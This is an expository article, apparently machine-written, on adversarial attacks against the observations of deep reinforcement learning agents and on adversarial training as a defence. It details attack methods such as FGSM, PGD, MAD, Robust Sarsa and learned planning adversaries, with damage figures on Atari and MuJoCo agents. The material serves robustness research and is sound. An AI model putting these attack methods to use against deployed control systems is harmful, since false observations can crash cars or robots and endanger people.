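# Adversarial training for deep reinforcement learning: limits against strong attacks and computational cost

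## Background: agents, perturbed observations and adversarial training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. As with networks that classify images, a very small, carefully chosen change to the input numbers can alter the network's output. An agent that plays a game well can then play it very badly, even though the game itself has not changed. Adversarial training, a method from image classification, is the most direct remedy. Developers attack the agent's inputs during training so that it learns to act well on corrupted input. Agents differ from classifiers in ways that make the method harder to get right and mean it takes more computation, and an agent that withstands the attacks used in its training can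 still fail badly under a stronger one.

### The agent and its task

The Atari game Pong illustrates the difference between a state and an observation. Two paddles knock a ball back and forth, with the agent controlling the right one and the computer the left. According to Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, which documents the standard software version, the agent has six actions and the screen is a grid of 210 × 160 coloured pixels, with colour values from 0 to 255. The *state* is the full situation inside the game, including the score and the positions and movement of the ball and paddles. The *observation* is what the agent receives, in this case the screen. The two differ even when nobody interferes, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is going. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave their agent the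 last four frames at once, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers per decision.

A *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. After every action, the game moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, which is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent, and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one full game, which ends when either side reaches 21 points, so the total reward ranges from −21 to 21.

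Training usually aims at the *return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. Most published scores are undiscounted totals per episode.

Two value functions describe how good a situation is. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent keeps to its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and keeps to its policy after that. In Pong, V is low when the ball is heading for a corner that the paddle cannot reach. Q separates the moves: when going up would meet the ball and going down would miss it, Q(s, up) is the larger. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the Bellman equation,

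Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the next action a′, and E stands for the average over chance events.

### Two training algorithms, and where an attack gets in

The deep Q-network (DQN), introduced by Mnih and colleagues, takes an observation and outputs an estimate of Q for each action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, except when it moves at random to explore. It stores the observation, action, reward and next observation from every step in a replay memory. Training draws random batches from this memory and moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). An attacker can change the observation just before the agent acts, or change the observations used to compute the target and the estimate, and the difference matters a good deal. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial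 State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) had agents collect experience under attack but computed the learning target from the true states as usual. On two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, these agents did about as well under attack as agents trained with standard Q-learning. The attack had changed which states the agents visited, but the update rule still aimed at the values of the task without an attacker.

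Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. In the version described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the current policy plays for a fixed number of steps to collect a batch of experience. A learned estimate of V helps to judge which actions turned out better than expected, and several passes over the batch make those actions more likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% per round. On seven simulated robot tasks, the average normalised score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. PPO then collects a fresh batch with the new policy. It keeps no older, clean experience to dilute the effect of an attack, so an attack during play affects everything PPO learns from in that round.

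DQN needs a short list of possible actions, which suits Atari games. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), notes that methods that adjust the policy directly cope naturally with actions that vary continuously. The usual example is robot control, which researchers usually test in the physics engine MuJoCo. In Hopper, one of its standard tasks, a one-legged figure has to hop forward. Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page lists 11 observed numbers (height, joint angles, velocities) and three actions, the torques at the joints. At each step, the agent earns 1 for staying upright plus an amount for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and stops early if the figure drops too low or its torso tilts by more than about 11 degrees. Researchers use simulations like these because they make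 it practical for an agent to fail millions of times, but the results don't establish how well it would control a car or a factory robot.

### Small changes to the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained the effect as many small changes adding up. Consider a linear function of n inputs whose weights have average size m. If every input shifts by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the output grows by εmn, which increases with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same. For the Pong agent's 28,224 input numbers and a shift of 1/255 each, the output grows by about 111 times the average weight size. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the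 same method to work. Random noise has much less effect because its shifts mostly cancel out.

The *perturbation budget* ε is the largest change that the attacker may make to any one input number at one step, measured in the ℓ∞ norm. (DQN and PPO papers also use ε for the exploration rate and the clipping range, respectively, which are unrelated to attacks.) For pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the customary budget is 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Robot observations mix metres, radians and speeds, so *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) normalises them before applying a budget, which is 0.075 for Hopper. The perturbation set B(s) contains all the observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s.

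An observation perturbation changes what the agent sees but not the environment itself. In Pong, for example, the attacker alters the pixels the agent receives, but not the ball's actual position or the score. The attack can do damage only by leading the agent to choose a bad action. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that steers into a wall because its GPS position is wrong, and they model this setting formally as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). Attackers can also target the rewards, the actions, the policy itself or the environment, for instance by changing a robot's mass or the friction of the floor. A defence against one of these kinds of attack need not help against another.

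Researchers discovered in 2017 that trained policies fail in this way. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents on four Atari games with DQN and two other algorithms, then attacked them with a one-step method that takes little computation. In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. In one Pong example, the agent would have hit the ball when given the clean screen but missed it when given the altered one. DQN agents were the most vulnerable. Perturbations computed on one policy also harmed other policies for the same game, though less, so an attacker doesn't need access to the target network. However, 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so the change disappears when the image is converted back to that format. An attack that small has to alter the values inside the software, which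 makes the experiment limited evidence about attacks through real cameras and screens.

Stronger attacks soon did more damage. Researchers compare an agent's *natural reward*, its total per episode when nobody attacks, with its *attack reward*, the total under a specified attack. Zhang and colleagues measured both for an ordinary DQN agent in Pong, using projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small steps and stays within the budget. With ten steps and a budget of 1/255, the average score over 50 episodes fell from 21, which means winning every point, to −21, which means losing every point. An ordinary PPO agent in Hopper fell from about 3,168 to 734 under the strongest of five attacks. Ordinary training still has this problem. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) starts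 from the premise that policies that perform well can fail under a small, bounded change to the observed state.

### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and his co-authors also trained a classifier on a mix of ordinary and attacked images of handwritten digits, continually computing new attacks against its current weights. Its error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same size instead, the error stayed at 86% or higher, so almost all of the benefit came from choosing harmful changes rather than from adding variety to the inputs.

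Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form. For a classifier with weights θ, an image x with the correct label y, and a loss L that measures how wrong the answer is, the aim is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of allowed changes δ. The inner maximum is the attack: find the change that makes the loss largest. The outer minimum is the training: find weights for which even that loss is small.

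For an agent the signs turn round, because a return is something to raise. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, state the problem as a search for the policy with the best performance under the worst observations. With ν for the adversary, the procedure that picks a perturbation at each step, this is

max over π of min over ν of E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

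where the agent chooses each action aₜ from the false observation ν(sₜ), which must lie in B(sₜ), while the reward and the next state follow from the true state sₜ.

If developers could solve the inner problem exactly, low loss or high return would be a guarantee. With large networks they generally cannot, so they use an attack algorithm instead, and if the attack stops short of the worst case, the outer step trains against perturbations that are too weak. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that one can never be certain an attack has found the most harmful input. They did find reassuring evidence for classifiers when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. That evidence concerns one input at a time, whereas an agent's adversary chooses a whole series of perturbations to lower the final score. Against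 a fixed policy, the adversary's task is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the false observations are its actions and the agent's losses are its rewards.

An agent's errors also affect its later decisions, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next. In Hopper, a wrong torque tilts the torso, the agent must choose its next action from that tilted position, and a fall at step 200 forfeits the reward from the remaining 800 steps. The perturbation that does the most immediate harm may therefore differ from the one that does the most harm by the end of the episode. These lasting effects also matter for training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that attacks that are too aggressive can make the task effectively unsolvable, leaving the agent nothing to learn from, while attacks that are too weak produce little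 robustness.

The training data also depend on the policy. A classifier's training images stay the same however badly it performs, but an agent gathers its own examples by acting. Mnih and colleagues describe how an agent that currently prefers to go left will fill its data with situations from the left-hand side. An attacker makes this effect worse. A Pong agent that misses every ball under attack collects experience of lost points and hardly any of long rallies, so it gets little practice in the positions it needs to master to win.

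### Attacking and verifying

Verification covers every perturbation within the budget, whereas an attack tests only some of them. If each of the 28,224 numbers in a Pong observation may go down one grey level, stay the same, or go up one, there are up to 3^28,224 possible observations at each moment of play, a figure with more than 13,000 digits. A ten-step attack tries ten. Verification uses the network's weights to compute lower and upper limits on its outputs that hold for every observation in B(s). Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, does this by passing an interval through the network layer by layer. If the lower limit for the chosen action is above the upper limits for all the others, no attack within the budget can change that move. Surviving an attack is much weaker evidence. One of the Pong agents that Zhang and colleagues trained for robustness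 kept its full score of 21 under ten-step PGD, yet their bounds could not prove any of its moves safe. A better attack might have beaten it, or the bounds might have been too loose to show that it was safe, since computed limits are usually wider than the true range of the outputs. Proofs about single moves also don't establish how many points the agent will score, and work such as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) seeks guarantees for performance over the whole task.

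## Stating the perturbation limit and the worst case

Calling an agent robust requires stating what the attacker may change and how much reward the agent still earns under the worst change allowed. The SA-MDP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes both statements exact. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a, s′), transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The SA-MDP adds a perturbation set B(s) for each state s.

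When the true state is s, the adversary ν picks a false observation ŝ = ν(s) from B(s), and the agent draws its action from π(· | ŝ). The reward and the next state still depend on the true state s.

The model assumes that the agent would see the whole state without an attacker, which isn't true of a single Pong frame. It also assumes that the adversary knows the policy, can attack at every step without penalty, and follows one fixed rule that depends only on the current state. B(s) is the adversary's only constraint, so the choice of B(s) largely determines how meaningful a robustness result is. Enlarging B(s) can lower the worst-case return but never raise it. A return proved for a budget of 1/255 therefore also holds for smaller budgets, but may not hold for 2/255.

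### The worst case for a fixed policy

Take a policy π that no longer changes, and write Ṽ(s) for its expected return from s under its optimal adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ].

The false observation enters only through π(a | ŝ). One can solve the equation for a small task by starting from any guess for Ṽ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 sweeps are enough to reduce it to a hundredth of its initial size.

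This is a Bellman equation with a minimum over observations where the usual one has a maximum over actions. The agent is fixed, so it is part of the environment in the adversary's own reinforcement learning problem. If the adversary shows ŝ, the next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a). This problem is an ordinary MDP, so an optimal adversary exists, it needs neither randomness nor memory, and it is the worst one from every starting state. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already set the problem up this way and pointed out that an attacker who doesn't know the policy can still learn the attack by trial and error, from the states and rewards alone.

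The term γṼ(s′) makes the optimal adversary plan ahead. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which such an adversary leads the agent step by step into a trap. An adversary that attacks each observation in isolation would miss this strategy.

In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove that the time needed to compute this optimal adversary grows only polynomially with the size of the task and of the policy. This helps the attacker in a task with a few thousand listed states. It helps much less in Pong, where the adversary must choose among whole images and Sun and colleagues judge learning it directly to be intractable. In practice, attackers train a neural network to approximate the optimal adversary.

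### Three states and no best policy

An ordinary MDP always has a single deterministic policy that is optimal from every state. Zhang and colleagues show with a three-state example that an SA-MDP may not have such a policy.

The states S1, S2 and S3 form a ring. Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state, and action 2 moves it to the next one, with S3 leading back to S1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for leaving S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. The usual optimal policy takes action 2 in S1 and action 1 in S2 and S3, so the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the return from any starting state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

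Now let B(s) contain all three states. The adversary shows S2 when the agent is in S1, so the agent stays. It shows S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3, so the agent moves on. Every action is wrong, and the policy is worth 0. A policy that chooses by coin toss at every step ignores the observed state, so it is worth 50 with or without an attack.

Only two deterministic policies ignore the observation, "always stay" and "always move on". The other six stay after some observations and move on after others, so the adversary can cause either action at any time and hold their value to 0. The table gives values under the optimal adversary. The last two rows show values from the same equation for agents that stay with a fixed probability regardless of the observation.

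| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual optimal policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

No deterministic policy does as well as the coin-flip policy from all three states, since "always stay" earns nothing from S1 and "always move on" earns about 33 from each. Even with randomness, no stationary policy is best from every state. A stationary policy reacts only to the current observation, and in the same way at every step. To be best, it would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, as "always stay" does, so it could never move while in those states. But the adversary can show it S1 there, so it would also have to stay whenever it saw S1. It would then be the same as "always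 stay", which earns 0 from S1, where the coin-flip policy earns 50.

The theorem's proof shows only that some tasks have no best stationary policy. The task it uses is also extreme, because B(s) contains every state and the observation therefore carries no information. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), which applies the SA-MDP to conversations with language models, overstates the theorem by summarising it as showing that optimal policies must be history-dependent or randomised.

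One solution is to weaken the objective. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends the model to several agents and maximises the worst-case return averaged over the starting states. It proves that such a policy always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The best policy then depends on where episodes begin. If episodes are equally likely to start in any of the three states, "always stay" is the best stationary policy, with an average return of 66.7. If every episode begins in S1, the agent should stay about 90% of the time, for a return of 60.7. Experiments measure something close to this averaged objective, because they average returns over episodes from the task's usual starting positions.

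### A fixed adversary, and why memory helps

An agent with memory can also withstand the adversary. If it knows that it begins in S1, it can move on once and then stay for good, which is worth 100 whatever the adversary shows it. No stationary policy can do this, because the agent must remember that it has already moved.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that when the adversary stays fixed and the agent adapts, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP the agent sees only an observation whose probability depends on the true state, and here the adversary sets those probabilities. If the adversary showed a different false state for each true one, the agent could learn the mapping and act as well as it would without the attack. The agent has difficulty when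 two true states that need different actions produce the same observation, though its earlier observations and actions can help it tell them apart.

Their demonstration is a small gridworld. The agent earns 1 for reaching a target, which ends the game, and loses 1 each time it enters a trap. The adversary may report the agent's position as any of the four neighbouring squares. The policy is an exact table, computed without a neural network, and it reaches the target when there is no adversary. Under its optimal adversary, it enters a trap repeatedly, so its undiscounted total reward falls without limit, although the discount factor of 0.9 used there keeps the discounted return from dropping below −10. The researchers then held this adversary fixed and gave the resulting POMDP to a standard solver, which found a controller with eight internal memory states that came close to a perfect reward.

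That success is against one adversary, which was optimal against the old policy and was not updated for the new one. In the three-state ring, an agent without memory can get its full 100 back against the fixed attack described above by swapping its responses, moving on when it sees S2 and staying when it sees S1. An adversary that adapts to the swap brings the agent back to 0. This is why some training methods update the agent and the adversary in turn.

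Computing the best defence is much harder than computing the best attack. McMahan and colleagues show that the best defence generally depends on the history, and that even an approximately optimal one is NP-hard to compute. False observations cause this difficulty. If the attacker can alter only states, actions or rewards, and the agent sees the state correctly, they give polynomial-time methods for many cases. POMDP solvers handle only tasks far smaller than those of deep reinforcement learning, so deep reinforcement learning researchers use recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step.

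### Two sources of weakness

The gridworld agent has no neural network, so its failure must have another cause. Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore distinguish two weaknesses, one in the network and one in the policy. A tiny change in input may make the network extract the wrong features, such as a wrong position for the ball in Pong. The policy may take a route where a small, plausible error about the agent's position leads to disaster, and even a perfect network would not remove that danger.

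Developers can try to fix the network by making its outputs change less when the input changes slightly, but fixing the policy may require the agent to take a different route. McMahan and colleagues give an example of such a route on a 10 × 10 grid with lava. The agent has 20 steps to cross from one corner to the other and earns 1 for each step at which it enters or remains on the goal. The attacker can interfere only in two areas near the edges. The usual optimal route passes through one of them and earns 3 without an attack, but −100 when the attacker falsifies the agent's position. A route between the two areas is just as short and still earns 3 under the strongest attack. This solution requires the agent to know where attacks are possible and a safe route of equal length to exist, neither of which is guaranteed in a real task.

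In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that in complex tasks, nearly all of a deep reinforcement learning agent's vulnerability comes from the network. They assume that no perturbation within the budget changes which action is truly best, and prove that an optimal robust policy then exists, is deterministic, and is the same as the usual optimal policy. Making the agent robust would therefore not require giving up any natural reward. The assumption is plausible in Pong, where a shift of one grey level hardly ever changes where the paddle should go. It is false in the three-state ring, and in the gridworld wherever neighbouring squares require different moves.

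Li and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that the states that violate it lie close to ties between actions or to sudden jumps in the true Q function, and they argue that such states take up very little volume in complicated tasks. I put less weight on volume than they do, though some readers may object, because an agent can spend much of its time in a small region, and an adversary that plans ahead has an incentive to steer it there.

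Li and colleagues' explanation of why ordinary training leaves the network exposed is persuasive whether or not the assumption holds. Standard Q-learning keeps the average error of the learned Q small. They construct a task in which this average error is arbitrarily small and the unattacked agent errs in almost no state, yet practically every state has a harmful perturbation within the budget. If the largest error anywhere is small instead, the exposed states shrink to a strip about 2ε wide. The construction proves that this vulnerability can occur, not that it is typical of trained networks, but it is consistent with a Pong agent that wins every point until someone attacks it. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the argument to methods that learn action probabilities, including PPO.

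### What a small change in behaviour can cost

If perturbations barely change the agent's behaviour, they should barely change its return. Zhang and colleagues turned this intuition into a bound in 2020. It uses the total variation distance D between two sets of action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. D is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they share no action. The bound is

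max over s of [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) ),

with α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · max |R|.

Here V is the value without an attack, and max |R| is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is 19,802 times the largest absolute reward. But if rewards are never negative, the agent can't lose more than 100 times the largest reward, because its value can't exceed that. The bound is therefore informative only when D is below 100/19,802, or about 0.005, which means that no perturbation in any state shifts more than about half a percentage point of probability from some actions to others. Russo and Proutiere's earlier bound has a different form but gives almost the same figure, 20,000 for a policy with a value of 100.

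For a deterministic agent, such as a DQN agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, D is either 0 or 1. If an attack can flip the action in even one state, including a state the agent never visits, D is 1 and the bound is useless. In the three-state ring, the bound on the usual optimal policy's loss is 19,802, while the real loss is 100. For the coin-tossing agent, D is 0 and the bound correctly gives no loss.

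The constant is large mainly because rare mistakes can cause large losses in some tasks, rather than because of careless algebra. Consider an agent that earns 1 per step as long as it takes the safe action, while the other action earns nothing and ends the episode. Without an attack, the agent always takes the safe action and its value is 100. If false observations make it choose the fatal action with probability 0.001 at each step, it loses about 9, while the bound allows a loss of 19.8. At a probability of 0.005, it loses about 33, while the bound allows 99. A valid bound of the same form that covers tasks like this one could not have a constant much smaller than half the current one.

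In a task where each action affects only that step's reward, the same 0.005 lowers total reward by at most 0.5, although the bound still allows a loss of 99. The distance D measures how strongly the agent reacts to a false observation, but not how harmful a wrong action is. Several training methods penalise D or a related quantity. As Zhang and colleagues noted in 2021, such a penalty acts on the network and does not explicitly correct a policy whose route runs beside a trap.

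## Choosing attacks for training and for testing

Nobody can compute the optimal adversary for a deep network that plays Pong or controls a robot, so developers use an attack that approximates it. Any attack that stays within B(s) gives an upper limit on the agent's worst-case average reward. If one attack cuts a Hopper agent's average reward to 636, the worst case is 636 or lower, apart from sampling error. A weak attack also gives a valid limit, but it may be far too high to be useful.

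Training and testing need different attacks. A training attack may have to run at each of several million steps, so it has to be quick, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* warns that it mustn't be so strong that the agent can't learn. Testers work with a finished policy, so they can spend far more computation on each agent. Testing with the same quick attack used in training shows only that the agent learned to withstand that attack.

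### Random noise and gradient steps

The simplest adversary adds uniform random noise within the budget. It needs no access to the agent and almost no computation, but most of its small changes cancel out. It is mainly useful as a control, because an attack that does less damage than random noise isn't working.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack that Huang and colleagues used in 2017. It computes

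ŝ = s + ε · sign( ∇L(s) ),

where L is a loss that the attacker wants to raise and ∇L(s) is its gradient, which shows how L changes with each input number. In the usual version, L rises as the agent's preferred action becomes less likely. Later papers call this objective MinBest. It takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back, and it needs the network's weights.

An attacker without access to the agent's weights can estimate the gradient by querying the agent. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) raise and lower one input value at a time and compare the outputs. This takes two queries per value, or 22 per decision for Hopper and 56,448 for Pong, whose input is four stacked frames. They consider this method too slow for real-time use. To reduce the number of queries, they sample some pixels at random, then explore only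 the neighbours of those with large gradients. They also reuse perturbations on later frames, since successive frames look alike.

FGSM assumes that the loss keeps rising in the same direction all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by recomputing the gradient after each small step:

ŝₖ₊₁ = Π[ ŝₖ + α · sign( ∇L(ŝₖ) ) ].

Here α is the step size and Π clips the result back into B(s). Ten steps take about ten times the computation of FGSM. At a budget of 1/255, ten-step PGD had a similar effect in other Atari games as in Pong. Zhang and colleagues (2020) report that it reduced the scores of ordinary DQN agents from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

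PGD is usually better than FGSM at raising L, but a higher L doesn't always mean a lower reward. Suppose a DQN agent values "up" at 0.80, "up and fire" at 0.79 and "down" at −0.50, and that firing has no effect at that moment. An untargeted attack only pushes the agent away from its preferred action, and the easiest switch is to "up and fire". This switch raises L without changing the game. If the agent's first choice was a mistake, switching actions can increase its reward.

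An attack reward above the natural reward is never evidence of robustness. B(s) includes the true observation, so the adversary can always leave it unchanged, and the worst-case reward can't exceed the natural reward. If the reward rises under attack by more than chance would explain, the attack has failed.

### Attacks that aim for a bad action

A targeted attack needs some measure of which actions are bad, and an obvious candidate is the critic, the value estimate that many agents learn during training. The critic attack, which Pattanaik and colleagues introduced in 2018, searches for the false observation that minimises

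Q( s, π(ŝ) ).

Q must use the true state s, because the action takes effect in that state. The original version of the attack gave the changing false observation to both Q and the policy. Zhang and colleagues (2020) corrected this and found that the corrected attack succeeded more often.

The attack depends on the quality of its critic. It follows the gradient of Q, so it works only if Q decreases towards actions that are really worse. A critic learns mostly from actions that the agent tried, and its estimates for other actions may be wrong or may change sharply after tiny changes. PGD then follows a misleading gradient to a harmless action. The agent doesn't use the critic when it runs, so the same policy could look more robust simply because its critic was worse.

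PPO has a further problem, because it learns V(s) but not Q(s, a). Some testers therefore look for the false observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). But V(ŝ) is the value of really being in ŝ, whereas the agent is still in s and only acts as if it were in ŝ. Minimising V can therefore make an agent more careful. For example, when a car approaches a wall, the observation with the lowest V shows the wall even closer, so a sensible driving policy correctly brakes. The observation that causes the crash shows an open road, which has a high V.

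Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this V-based attack on PPO agents because PPO doesn't learn a Q-function. On Humanoid, where a simulated human figure has to walk, an ordinary agent scored 5,271 without an attack, 5,495 under the critic attack and 5,648 under random noise. The same agent scored 1,140 under an attack that didn't use a critic. A tester who had tried only random noise and the critic attack would have wrongly concluded that the agent was robust.

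That attack, maximal action difference (MAD), looks for the false observation that changes the agent's behaviour most. PPO usually draws continuous actions from a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ, and for such policies MAD maximises

( μ(s) − μ(ŝ) )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( μ(s) − μ(ŝ) ).

With a single torque, the difference that MAD maximizes is the squared change in the mean torque divided by the variance of the agent's random variation around that mean. MAD needs the policy's weights and several gradient steps per decision. Plain gradient ascent can't start from the true observation, where both the difference and its gradient are zero. MAD therefore adds random noise to the gradient steps, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

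MAD maximises a measure closely related to the distance D in the bound on lost return. Like D, this measure reflects how much an action changes, not how much harm the change does. A large change in torque may have no effect while a robot's leg is in the air, whereas a small change at landing may tip the robot over, but MAD selects the larger change in both situations.

Robust Sarsa measures harm again, but with a critic that the tester trains specifically for the attack. The tester runs the finished policy, records each state, action, reward, next state and next action (the initials give Sarsa its name), and fits Q by minimising

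Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]².

The first sum makes Q consistent with the rewards the agent received. The second penalises sudden changes in Q when the action changes slightly, by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives the attack a reliable slope to follow. The weight λ balances the two sums. The tester then runs the critic attack as before, using this Q. The method needs extra simulator runs and the policy's weights, but not the critic from the agent's training. It works for PPO, and a poor training critic can't make the agent look more robust than it is.

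### Adversaries that plan ahead

Robust Sarsa would be short-sighted even with a perfect Q, because Q(s, a) estimates the return if nobody attacks the agent again after action a. The attack therefore picks the action that would do the most harm if there were no further attacks, although it will interfere at the next step too.

Suppose an adversary can use a false observation to make a walking robot either pause, which loses 2 points, or step towards a ledge, which loses 1 because the robot would normally step straight back. At the ledge, a second false observation would make it fall and lose 100. A perfect Q is lower for the pause, so an attack based on Q makes the robot pause every time and never leads it to the ledge. A planning adversary makes the robot step towards the ledge first because that makes the larger loss possible. FGSM, PGD and MAD have the same limitation as the Q-based attack,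 since each solves a separate problem at every observation.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to solve the optimal adversary's decision problem. Later papers call this learned adversary SA-RL. The network receives the true state and outputs a change to each input number, and the program clips the result to B(s). PPO updates the network after each batch of experience, and over time it learns sequences of perturbations that lead to large losses.

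SA-RL doesn't need the agent's weights, but training each adversary requires a separate reinforcement learning run, which may produce a weak adversary. The adversary must choose a value for each of the agent's inputs, of which there are 11 in Hopper and 28,224 in Pong. In Pong, trial and error therefore gives very little information about which pixel changes helped.

Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2021, reduces this search by dividing the work. A *director*, trained by reinforcement learning, decides which way to push the agent's behaviour. An *actor*, which is an optimisation procedure and does no learning, finds the perturbation that pushes it that way. Against a DQN agent in Pong, the director picks one of the six actions, for example "down". The actor then uses gradients to look for the observation in B(s) that maximises

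π(down | ŝ) − max over a ≠ down of π(a | ŝ).

After the agent acts, the director receives the negative of the agent's reward. The director learns to choose among six options instead of setting 28,224 pixel values, and it can still plan ahead. If the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the budget allows. For continuous actions, the director chooses a target action, and the actor brings the agent's action as close to that target as possible.

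Sun and colleagues prove that this division can still produce an optimal adversary if the director learns the best directions and the actor solves its problem exactly. This works because some optimal adversary always pushes the policy to the edge of what the budget allows in some direction. In practice, the actor uses approximate gradient methods and the director may learn poorly. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD also needs the agent's weights, which a developer testing their own agent has but an outside attacker often doesn't.

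### Results on undefended agents

The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes for ordinary PPO agents on four simulated robot tasks. Walker2d is a two-legged walker, HalfCheetah a two-legged runner and Ant a four-legged robot. The PA-AD results come from Sun and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues (2021). Both sets of results use the same budgets, and their natural rewards match.

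| Attack | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Ant (ε = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Critic attack | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| MAD on an imitator | 2,234 | 2,786 | 1,637 | 3,668 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| SA-RL | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
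| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

On Ant, the agent keeps 87% of its reward under the critic attack but only 5% under the Robust Sarsa attack, so a tester who used only the critic attack would have greatly overestimated the agent's robustness. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the critic attack does less damage than random noise, so withstanding it there is almost no evidence of robustness.

Agents in Ant and HalfCheetah earn reward for moving forwards, so an agent that stops or falls over ends up with little reward. Robust Sarsa reduces agents' scores to roughly that level. Planning lets the learned adversary push scores below zero by making the agents travel backwards, which takes a long run of coordinated false observations.

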